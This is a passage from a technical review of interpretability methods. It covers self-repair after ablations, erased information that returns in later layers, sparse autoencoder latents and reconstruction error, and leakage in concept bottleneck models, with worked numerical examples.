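Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it, the change in the score is

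(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale would therefore produce almost all of the 0.3 in the earlier example, even if no other component changed its output.

On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount, and they treat it only as a rough guide. They recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablations, or at least not setting outputs to zero, because zeroing can shorten the residual stream vector more than other replacements do.

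They traced another part of the repair to neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds *x* to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*, and the measured self-repair is 0.7*x*. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

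### Components that already oppose the feature

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) turn this idea into a general explanation of self-repair. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation, which they call counterweights, were already opposing the feature in the unaltered model, and that the ablation only releases this opposition.

The researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, called doses *λ*. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose,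 but the researcher doesn't choose it. For example, setting a neuron to zero gives a different dose for each pair of statements.

Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component *r* to the right answer was close to a straight line:

*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = ownᵣ + *γ*ᵣ*λ*.

The first term does not depend on the dose, and *γ*ᵣ measures how strongly the component responds to the dose. A counterweight has a negative *γ*ᵣ. If a head contributes 0.5*λ* and a counterweight contributes −0.3*λ*, together they add 0.2 to the score in the unaltered model, where *λ* = 1, and nothing at a dose of 0. Removing the head's signal therefore lowers the score by 0.2, as in Rushing and Nanda's example, although the counterweight contributes −0.3*λ* at every dose.

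Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda's much higher figure is compatible with this, because moving a neuron towards its value on another statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

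The main experiments cover one task, and the components came from a list of those whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. But in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

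Suppose removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2. The later component that makes up the difference could be a counterweight that contributes −0.3 in the unaltered model and nothing once the head is removed, or a backup that contributes nothing until the head is removed and then adds 0.3. The table shows how the score would change in each case.

| Intervention | Counterweight | Dormant backup |
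| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the head | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Remove the head, hold the later component at its original output | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove only the later component | +0.3 | 0 |
| Remove both | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Halve the head's signal | −0.1 | −0.25, if the backup stays off |

Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, but that test can't distinguish between these accounts. They also found that removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Extra damage from joint removal isn't decisive either, because in the table the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.3 in both cases.

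The real backup heads fit neither column exactly. Together they added 0.57 to the right name's lead before any removal, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposed to the answer. A component can help the answer and still have a negative slope. With ownᵣ at 0.8 and *γ*ᵣ at −0.3, it contributes 0.5 normally and 0.8 once the signal is gone. It is still unclear whether the backups respond in proportion to the loss or switch on at some threshold. Their contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, which fits a proportional response, but three heads allow too few steps to establish a straight line. The intermediate doses in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are better evidence against a sharp switch, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

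Several repair mechanisms can also operate at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into released suppression, extra contributions from other components, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, heads that suppress the answer reduced its lead by 0.41 in the unaltered model, and removing the ten heads that most supported the answer released 0.32 of this suppression. Repair also occurred when the researchers stored ten heads' weights at lower numerical precision instead of removing the heads. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the output fell by only 0.54.

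These mechanisms have different implications for a claim of isolation. A counterweight needs no other source of information. If the head and its counterweight were the only components that favoured the right answer, removing the head would lower the score from 0.2 to zero, leaving the model to guess. A counterweight can make a feature look less important than it is, but it cannot keep the prediction right. Normalisation only amplifies what other components have written. A backup that supplies the right name, however, must get it from somewhere other than the removed heads. In GPT-2 Small, the name is still available at an earlier position in the prompt, so the removed heads did not isolate it.

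### An erased quantity that returned one layer later

Information can also return without any component responding to its loss. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical data, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They used the model's representations to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe. The inputs were nine measurements, mostly of brightness, and an image divided into 576 patches, each with its own position in the transformer.

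The image shows how widely a galaxy's light is spread. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact spot of the same brightness, the predictions explained less of the variance in redshift (*R*² fell from 0.931 to 0.556). The loss was greatest for the most spread-out galaxies, which suggests that the predictions use the spread of the light.

They found no single head that held the information about the spread. In the first of the model's 12 layers, a probe on the best head predicted the spread with an *R*² of 0.767, but a probe on the other 11 heads did just as well, at 0.771. Removing the best head barely changed the redshift predictions.

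They then applied LEACE, the linear erasure formula, to the whole output of the first layer. A new probe's *R*² for the spread fell from 0.903 to zero. But immediately after the next layer's attention step, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure.

One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the erasure to the average over all positions, so its guarantee does not cover individual positions. Suppose two positions hold *y* and −*y*. Their average is zero, so a probe on the average can't read *y*. But an attention head that gives the positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2 outputs 0.6*y*, and a probe can read *y* perfectly from that output. The next layer could do this as part of its normal computation. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model rebuilds the erased representation or forms a different one.

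The erasure still made redshift harder to predict from the model's final representation. The *R*² of a new linear probe there fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while an erasure fitted to shuffled values of the spread lowered it only to 0.908. Right after the erasure, the redshift probe's *R*² had dropped by 0.105, so later layers recovered about half of the loss. The information about spread that returned may not have fully replaced what LEACE removed. The erasure may also have removed some information about redshift itself, since spread and redshift can be correlated.

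### Removing a direction at one layer or at every layer

Later layers may write a removed direction back, so researchers can remove it at every layer. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. On requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, the model sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali calculated the difference between the average representations for these two responses at layer 40, then projected that direction out at all 80 layers. Each half of the 100 requests was used to test the direction calculated from the other half.

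| Clarifying questions in 50 requests | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered model | 21 | 23 |
| Direction removed at all layers | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed at all layers | 19 | 23 |

The direction clearly contributes to the behaviour, but something else supports it in the remaining 9 and 5 cases. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at every layer because later layers might otherwise restore it, but did not test removal at only one layer, so the results don't show how much removal at the other 79 layers mattered.

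Steering at layer 40 alone had a larger effect than removal at all 80 layers. On the first set of test requests, a strong push away from clarifying questions eliminated them, while removal left nine. As with swapping and zeroing in the two-copy example, a strong push can override evidence that a removal leaves in place.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares narrow and wide removals in models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a single concept's direction only during the second loop left all 42 answers unchanged, because later loops derived the concept again. When the removal was not confined to that loop, 71% of the answers were unchanged. Removing ten directions during the second loop left only 6 of the 42 answers unchanged, although ten directions can also carry information about other things. In another model, Huginn, removing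 the direction in the last group of loops had the same effect as removing it in all of them, with 17 of 28 answers unchanged either way. How much removal is enough therefore depends on the model.

Removal at every layer still misses a copy of the information that lies along a different direction, or in a different residual stream if the model has more than one. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75% to 81% of the change, which they interpret as redundancy. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82%, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

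These percentages don't show that one stream makes up for the loss of another. Peng and colleagues measured changes in the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two streams made equal contributions that added up, restoring one would halve the change and cut the divergence to a quarter, which is a 75% recovery without any compensation. Removing whole streams is not a small change, so this comparison is only approximate, but the recovery for streams 0 and 2 is close to what addition alone would produce.

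## Accounting for what sparse autoencoder features leave out

Many researchers now take their features from sparse autoencoders. Information outside one of these features can lie in the autoencoder's other features, or in the part of the representation that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

### Latents and reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a representation *x* into a long list of numbers called latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximation of *x*. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. The latents are

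*z* = σ(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

where *W*, *b* and *c* are learned and σ sets most entries to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, σ keeps only the *k* largest. Each latent *zᵢ* has a direction *dᵢ*, and the decoder adds up the active latents times their directions. The reconstruction error *ε* is whatever this sum misses, so

*x* = *b* + Σ*zᵢdᵢ* + *ε*.

Training makes *ε* small while limiting how many latents are active at once. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has about 16,000 latents, and about 60 of them are active on a typical word.

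Even very large autoencoders lack latents for some concepts the model can use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. Any information about the other boroughs at that layer must have been in more general latents, in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, or in both.

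### Splitting, absorption and latents that never fire

In feature splitting, an autoencoder divides a concept among several narrower latents. It might learn separate latents for contracts, statutes and court rulings instead of one for legal text. Removing the contract latent has no effect on how the model handles a statute. A researcher who labelled that latent "legal text" from a few examples would wrongly conclude that the model barely uses the concept.

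Feature absorption is harder to notice because the latent's label may be right for most inputs. Suppose the representation of "Paris" is the sum of a direction for cities and a direction for Paris. The autoencoder could reproduce it with two active latents, but a single latent that points along the sum can reproduce it with a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours a general city latent that fires for most cities but not for Paris. Removing the city latent doesn't change the representation of Paris, because the Paris latent also encodes that Paris is a city. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that earlier research on language models found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not solve this problem.

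Bal describes a related failure in which a latent has the right direction but never fires when its quantity is present. To measure how often this happens, Bal trained a small network that represents 22 quantities in eight dimensions, so that the true direction of each quantity was known. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired for their quantity, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one, even though some of those 17 had almost exactly the right direction.

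Removing a latent that isn't active subtracts zero times its direction, so the output can't change. The unchanged output therefore isn't evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity being tested. Steering, which adds the latent's direction, can still change the output. Bal's network stored some quantities in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and a latent along their shared line fired for only one of the two. For five pairs, removing the latent had no effect on the output for the other quantity, but adding the latent's direction changed the outputs for both.

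Researchers should check that a latent is active on the test inputs before interpreting an ablation that has no effect. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, Bal found matching latents for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inactive on the test inputs.

### Removing several latents together

If several latents may hold the same information, the obvious next step is to remove them together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The redundancy ratio compares the effect of removing latents A and B together with the sum of their separate effects:

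*R* = |*d*ₐᵦ| / (|*d*ₐ| + |*d*ᵦ|),

where each *d* is the change in a later latent's activity, measured in standard deviations. For 20 pairs of latents related to the same biological process, the median ratio was 0.74. For triplets, the average was 0.59. If the separate effects are equal, these ratios mean that removing two latents has about 1.5 times the effect of removing one, and removing three has about 1.8 times the effect.

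A spare copy would not produce a ratio below one, although Kendiukhov interprets these ratios as massive redundancy. The table shows three simple arrangements, with effects in arbitrary units.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B add separate contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A acts only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough without the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite value |

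Spare copies raise the ratio above 1, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small did. Ratios between 0.5 and 1 are consistent with latents that lie partly on the same path. This is plausible for the triplets, since each combined latents from layers 0, 5 and 11, and removing an early latent can change the later ones. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects of joint removal in the triplets were larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is weak evidence against spare copies among these latents. Kendiukhov measured changes in latents at layer 17, not in the model's predictions, so the ratios don't show how much removing the latents would change the model's output.

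A more direct test is to remove a set of latents and see whether removing more does further damage. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The study selected the latents that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it first wrote out its reasoning. Removing these shared latents lowered the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other active latents hardly changed it. Removing both groups did almost no more damage than removing the shared latents alone.

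Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared latents are complete, meaning they account for the whole causal effect. The result suggests that most of the other latents contribute little. But if the first removal brings the answer's probability close to zero, a second removal can't lower it much further, whatever the remaining latents contain. The test is more informative when the answer remains likely after the first removal, because a drop after the second then shows that the additional latents were contributing to the answer.

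### Whether another autoencoder learns the same latents

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different latents, so a feature that seems to isolate a quantity in one may have no counterpart in the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested how often the effect of an ablation carries over from one autoencoder to the other.

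Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings. A matching procedure paired the latents of every two autoencoders so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li removed a latent and, in a separate run, its match, then compared the resulting changes in the model's output, *δ* and *δ*′:

output error = Σ‖*δ*′ − *δ*‖² / Σ‖*δ*‖².

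A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25, the error for a match whose effect is half as large as the original latent's but otherwise identical. Li also tried replacing the match with a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's latents, in case that autoencoder had split the original latent into several.

| Model and layer | Latents | Matches that passed, of 2,560 | Weighted sums that passed |
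| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,852 |

When Li shuffled the matches at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the successes are not due to chance. But even in the best setting, 30% of the ablations did not transfer.

Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different parts of an image, so similar directions are not enough. At the layer where the removal happens, the error equals 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*, where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, *ρ* measures how well the latents' activity agrees across the image, and *r* is their relative strength. If the directions and strengths are identical but *ρ* is 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit.

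The weighted sums helped very little, so simple splitting does not explain most of the failures. How an autoencoder divides a representation into latents therefore depends partly on the training run. A researcher who claims that a latent isolates a quantity should repeat the removal with an autoencoder trained from another seed. Li's results come from image models and concern the whole output, not a named quantity, so the rates for language models could be quite different.

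### What the error contains

Much of the reconstruction error has a simple relationship to the representation, so it matters more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix *B* to predict the error *ε* from the representation *x*, then tested it on new text. For autoencoders trained on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, *Bx* explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same words as small ones.

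This predictability means that the error could hold a copy of almost anything a linear probe can read from the representation. If *B* is invertible, any weighted sum *w*·*x* equals *v*·(*Bx*) with *v* = (*B*ᵀ)⁻¹*w*, so a probe on *Bx* could recover it exactly. In practice, a probe on the error may do worse, because *B* may shrink some directions to almost nothing and the rest of the error acts as noise. Training a probe on *ε* tests whether a given quantity can be recovered. The part of the error that no matrix can predict may also contain the quantity, because that part is still determined by *x*, though not linearly.

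Later layers respond to both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the sparse autoencoder's error. When Engels and colleagues added either part to the reconstruction and fed the result to the model, it recovered some of the lost prediction quality, roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

An autoencoder's training data also affects which information ends up in its error. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. On such text, these autoencoders explained up to 20% more of the variance than general ones, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. Information in a general autoencoder's error may therefore have its own latent in a specialised one.

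Some of the error helps a model's predictions and some harms them. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two using the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the representation would most increase the probability of the actual next word. They split the error into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, added each to the reconstruction, and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability.

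| What later layers received | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the error along the gradient | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular error | 4.108 |

The average cosine between the error and the gradient had a magnitude of about 0.01, so the helpful part of the error, which lay along the gradient, was only about 1% of its length. Reconstruction scores depend on squared length, so recovering or losing this part would barely change them. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the latents hold everything a prediction uses.

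The harm from the perpendicular part is specific to this kind of autoencoder, which picks a different layer for each word according to its influence on the prediction. Its reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by about 0.20 relative to the original representations. An ordinary TopK autoencoder on the same model raised cross-entropy by 0.10, so the TopK autoencoder's error as a whole was useful to the model. The gradient also covers everything that affects the next word, so to test a claim about one quantity, a researcher could use the gradient of the score difference between the two answers that depend on that quantity.

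The error causes a further problem for circuit tracing, in which researchers map how latents in one layer influence latents in later layers and finally the output. To make the map account for the model's full computation, they include an error node at each site. An error node has arrows to later layers, which the error affects, but no incoming arrows, because no latents explain it. The quantity under study can therefore influence the output through an error node without being labeled anywhere on the map.

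Researchers use a replacement score to measure what share of the influence between input and output runs through latents rather than error nodes. The lower the score, the more the output could depend on information outside the named latents. Even when the score is high, the small share that runs through error nodes may be enough to support a prediction, as the weaker coordinate is in the two-copy example. Error nodes are also hard to trace back to their causes. Engels and colleagues could predict at most about 10% of the error at one layer from the autoencoder reconstructions of the components that feed into it.

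### Why an ablation should add the error back

A researcher who removes a latent has to decide what to do with the error *ε*. The simplest procedure encodes *x*, sets the latent to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer. This removes both the latent and *ε*, so any drop in performance could come from either.

The solution is to add the original error back. If *S* is the set of removed latents, the later layers then receive

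(*b* + Σ*zᵢdᵢ* − Σ_S *zᵢdᵢ*) + *ε* = *x* − Σ_S *zᵢdᵢ*,

which is the original representation minus the contributions of the removed latents. If *S* is empty, the model runs exactly as it normally would.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used this procedure on Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt gives several sets of words, each with a label, and the model must give the label of the set that appears in a new list. For example, the set "produce" and "smell" might have the label "find". They selected latents that were active at the end of the prompt in at least 90% of examples for each set of labels. They then removed these latents at that position only, in examples the model had answered correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of other latents with similar activity, and repeated this 20 times.

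| Autoencoder | Latents removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after control removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka (a variant of TopK) | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| ReLU (sets negative entries to zero) | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |

Removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, even though the reconstruction error and all the other latents were still in place. So for most examples, nothing else at that position was enough to produce the correct answer, and later layers could not compensate. This is better evidence that the nine latents are necessary than the same drop would have been if the error had been left out.

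The result doesn't show that the nine latents contain the answer, because a latent can be necessary for a prediction without isolating the information that determines it. These latents are active on nearly every example, so knowing that one is active does little to identify the right label, although knowing its strength might help more. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such latents support an operation, such as looking up a label, while the label itself comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

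In the ReLU result, the model still answered 76.5% of examples correctly after the removal. Both the other latents and the added-back error remained, so the result doesn't show which of them supported those answers.

An autoencoder for the original two-copy network, with its weights of 0.7 and 0.3, makes the problem clearer. Suppose the autoencoder has one latent for *y* = 1, with direction (1, 0), and another for *y* = −1, with direction (−1, 0). Its reconstruction is (*y*, 0) and its error is (0, *y*), so the second copy lies entirely in the error. (A well-trained autoencoder would capture both copies in such a simple case, but one that has to represent thousands of quantities can't capture everything.)

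| What later layers receive | Representation | Score | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (*y*, *y*) | *y* | all correct |
| Reconstruction alone | (*y*, 0) | 0.7*y* | all correct |
| Both latents removed, error added back | (0, *y*) | 0.3*y* | all correct |
| Both latents removed, error left out | (0, 0) | 0 | none possible |

The latents seem unnecessary when the error is added back, but essential when it is left out of both runs so that the comparison starts from the reconstruction. This difference reveals that the error contains a copy of the latents' information, so it is worth running both comparisons. Hoang and colleagues left the error out of both runs in a separate analysis of how single latents change the output, which also keeps the error from distorting the comparison.

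Adding the error back can restore part of the feature that the researcher meant to remove. If the true strength of a feature is 1 but its latent accounts for only 0.9, the error contains the remaining 0.1, in the same direction. Subtracting the latent's contribution therefore leaves a weak copy of the feature. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma autoencoders were about 10% shorter than the original representations, so such leftovers may be common. Projecting out the latent's direction as well would remove them, along with anything else that lies along that direction.

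### Keeping only the selected latents

How researchers treat the error matters even more when they keep only the selected latents to test whether those latents are sufficient. In the example above, the model would still get every prediction right if a researcher kept the error but none of the latents. Any random set of latents would therefore score 100%, as would the selected set. Researchers should leave the error out of this test or first measure how well the model does with the error alone.

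Random sets can also do well without the error if the information is spread across many latents. Suppose 101 latents each indicate the right answer 60% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the network follows the majority, which is right about 98% of the time. A random set of 51 of these latents is still right about 93% of the time, which preserves almost 90% of the advantage over guessing. If a carefully chosen set of 51 also reaches 93%, that accuracy is no evidence that the choice was better than random.

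For this reason, a result from keeping a set of latents needs to be compared with results from many random sets of the same size and similar activity. Removing the same latents is a useful second check. In this example, removing 51 latents leaves 50 others that do nearly as well, so the selected set is sufficient but not necessary. In the experiment with nine latents, removing the selected set severely reduced performance, but removing comparable sets reduced it by only about 6 percentage points.

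Comparing the whole autoencoder with a random one can also help. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on these evaluations therefore doesn't show that training found the directions the model uses.

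### Dividing a truth probe into latents

Autoencoders can also help to explain an existing probe. If a probe reads the weighted sum *w*·*x*, the autoencoder equation divides its reading into

*w*·*x* = *w*·*b* + Σ*zᵢ*(*w*·*dᵢ*) + *w*·*ε*.

Each latent contributes its activity times the alignment between its direction and the probe, and the error contributes the last term. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this division to ask which latents were responsible for a truth probe's causal effect. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to give the wrong answer ("True" or "False"), and removed various sets of latents at layer 20 while leaving the error in place.

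They ranked the latents by their alignment with the probe, |*w*·*dᵢ*|, and separately by how strongly a small change in each latent would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would have produced about 2. The "shared" set in the table contains 16 latents that ranked high on both lists.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
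| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Complete |
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared latents | 12.1% | 5% |
| The probe's own top 16 latents | 6.8% | 16% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The latents most aligned with the probe did poorly partly because ranking latents by alignment ignores their activations, *zᵢ*. If a latent points along the probe but rarely fires, removing it usually does nothing. Removing the latents that contributed most to the probe's reading, a measure that includes activation, had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction.

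Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared latents recover two-thirds of the direction's effect, since 12.1 is two-thirds of 18.1. But removing these latents changed the probe's reading by only 5%, so most of their effect probably came from parts of their directions that the probe doesn't measure. The flip rates also don't add up like shares of a total, since removing 96 shared latents flipped 31% of answers, far more than removing the entire probe direction, while removing 126 flipped only 10%.

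In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. A general push towards "False" could produce this pattern even if the model could still tell true statements from false. Tiwari and colleagues tracked the original probe and did not train a new one after each removal, so a copy of the truth information may have survived in the other latents or in the error.

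## Measuring leakage in models built around named concepts

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a finished network and name its latents afterwards. With a concept bottleneck model, they name the concepts first and then train the network to base its predictions on them.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder turns an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, into a score for each concept, such as whether the lesion has streaks. The label predictor, often just a weighted sum, turns those scores into a final label, such as melanoma. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

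1. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, and the label predictor learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
3. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising *λ* × (concept error) + (label error). A small *λ* puts little weight on getting the concepts right, and *λ* = 0 gives an ordinary network.

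People can also correct the model. If a doctor sees streaks that the encoder missed, she sets that concept to 1, and the label predictor calculates a new label.

The bottleneck was meant to ensure that only the concepts could support the label, since the label predictor receives nothing else. This is plausible for hard concepts, which are exactly 0 or 1. But many models pass on soft scores, usually the probability that each concept is present.

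### What a soft score can carry

Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers using a single concept, "has stripes", and the two animals are equally common. The true value of the concept is 1 for both animals, so it carries 0 bits about the species. But if the encoder gives every zebra a score of 0.9 and every tiger 0.8, the score carries 1 bit. The label predictor can then identify every animal by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this leakage, because both scores round to the correct value, 1.

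The score still isolates the information the prediction uses, since the label predictor sees nothing else. The concept it is named after does not.

Joint training encourages this kind of leakage, because the encoder can reduce the label error by adding information to its scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it also happens in sequential training, where the encoder never sees the labels. They took images of handwritten digits, left out every four and five, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. But a label predictor trained on the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

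The scores were informative because they depended on an image's distance from the encoder's boundary between fours and other digits, so they also indicated where the image lay relative to other images. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

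In another of their experiments, the label was positive whenever at least two of three independent properties were present. They trained a model jointly with only two of the properties as concepts. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, the label depends entirely on the third. Predictions based only on the true values of the two concepts can therefore reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing property with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the true concepts contained no information about it.

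Hard concepts are safer, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Accurate predictions from many concepts are therefore weak evidence that the concepts' meanings matter. This isn't leakage under the usual definition if the true values of those concepts carry the same information.

### Side channels

Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so some designers add a side channel to give the label predictor the information the concepts lack. But the side channel can also carry a second copy of the concepts, which is leakage outside the feature. Adding unlabelled capacity doesn't reliably keep other information out of the concept scores either. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled entry to their two-concept model, the entry did not consistently learn the missing property, and it sometimes contained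 information about the two named concepts.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, measure how much a model relies on each path. They train the label predictor on the true concepts, so it can't learn to use extra information in the concept scores, and any leakage has to come through the side channel. They could have measured the correlation or mutual information between the two paths, but they argue that nobody knows how low these would have to be to prevent leakage. Instead, they recommend three interventions on the trained model:

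- replace the predicted concepts with the true ones
- replace the predicted concepts with those of a randomly chosen input
- replace the side channel's contents with those of a randomly chosen input

If the concepts are enough to determine the label and the model relies on them, randomizing the concepts should reduce accuracy to about chance, and randomizing the side channel should have little effect. With the true concepts, the model should be as accurate as one with no side channel, and any shortfall indicates leakage.

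The expected results differ when the concepts are incomplete. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, and the group is the only concept. Knowing the group raises the accuracy of a guess from 1% to 20%. The table shows what the random interventions would do to a model that is otherwise always right.

| What the side channel holds | Accuracy with random concepts | Accuracy with a random side channel |
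| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the five kinds in the group it is | 5% | 20% |
| The complete answer, which the label predictor uses alone | 100% | 1% |

In the first case, random concepts give the right answer only when the other input belongs to the same group, which happens one time in 20. In the second, the concepts do not affect the prediction.

These interventions can miss a weaker copy, just as swapping the complement can. If the concept score and the side channel held the two coordinates of the two-copy example, both random interventions would give the same accuracy as in a model without leakage. Setting the concept score to zero would expose the copy in the side channel.

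### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of leakage into two scores. For a concept *cᵢ*, its learned score *ĉᵢ* and a label *y*, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(*ĉᵢ*;*y*) − I(*cᵢ*;*y*)] / H(*y*)),

where H(*y*) is the entropy of the label, the number of bits needed on average to specify it. In the zebra example, the score carries 1 bit, the true concept 0 bits and the label 1 bit, so CTL has its maximum value of 1.

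The interconcept leakage score measures how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(*ĉᵢ*;*ĉⱼ*)/√(H(*ĉᵢ*)H(*ĉⱼ*)) − I(*cᵢ*;*cⱼ*)/√(H(*cᵢ*)H(*cⱼ*))).

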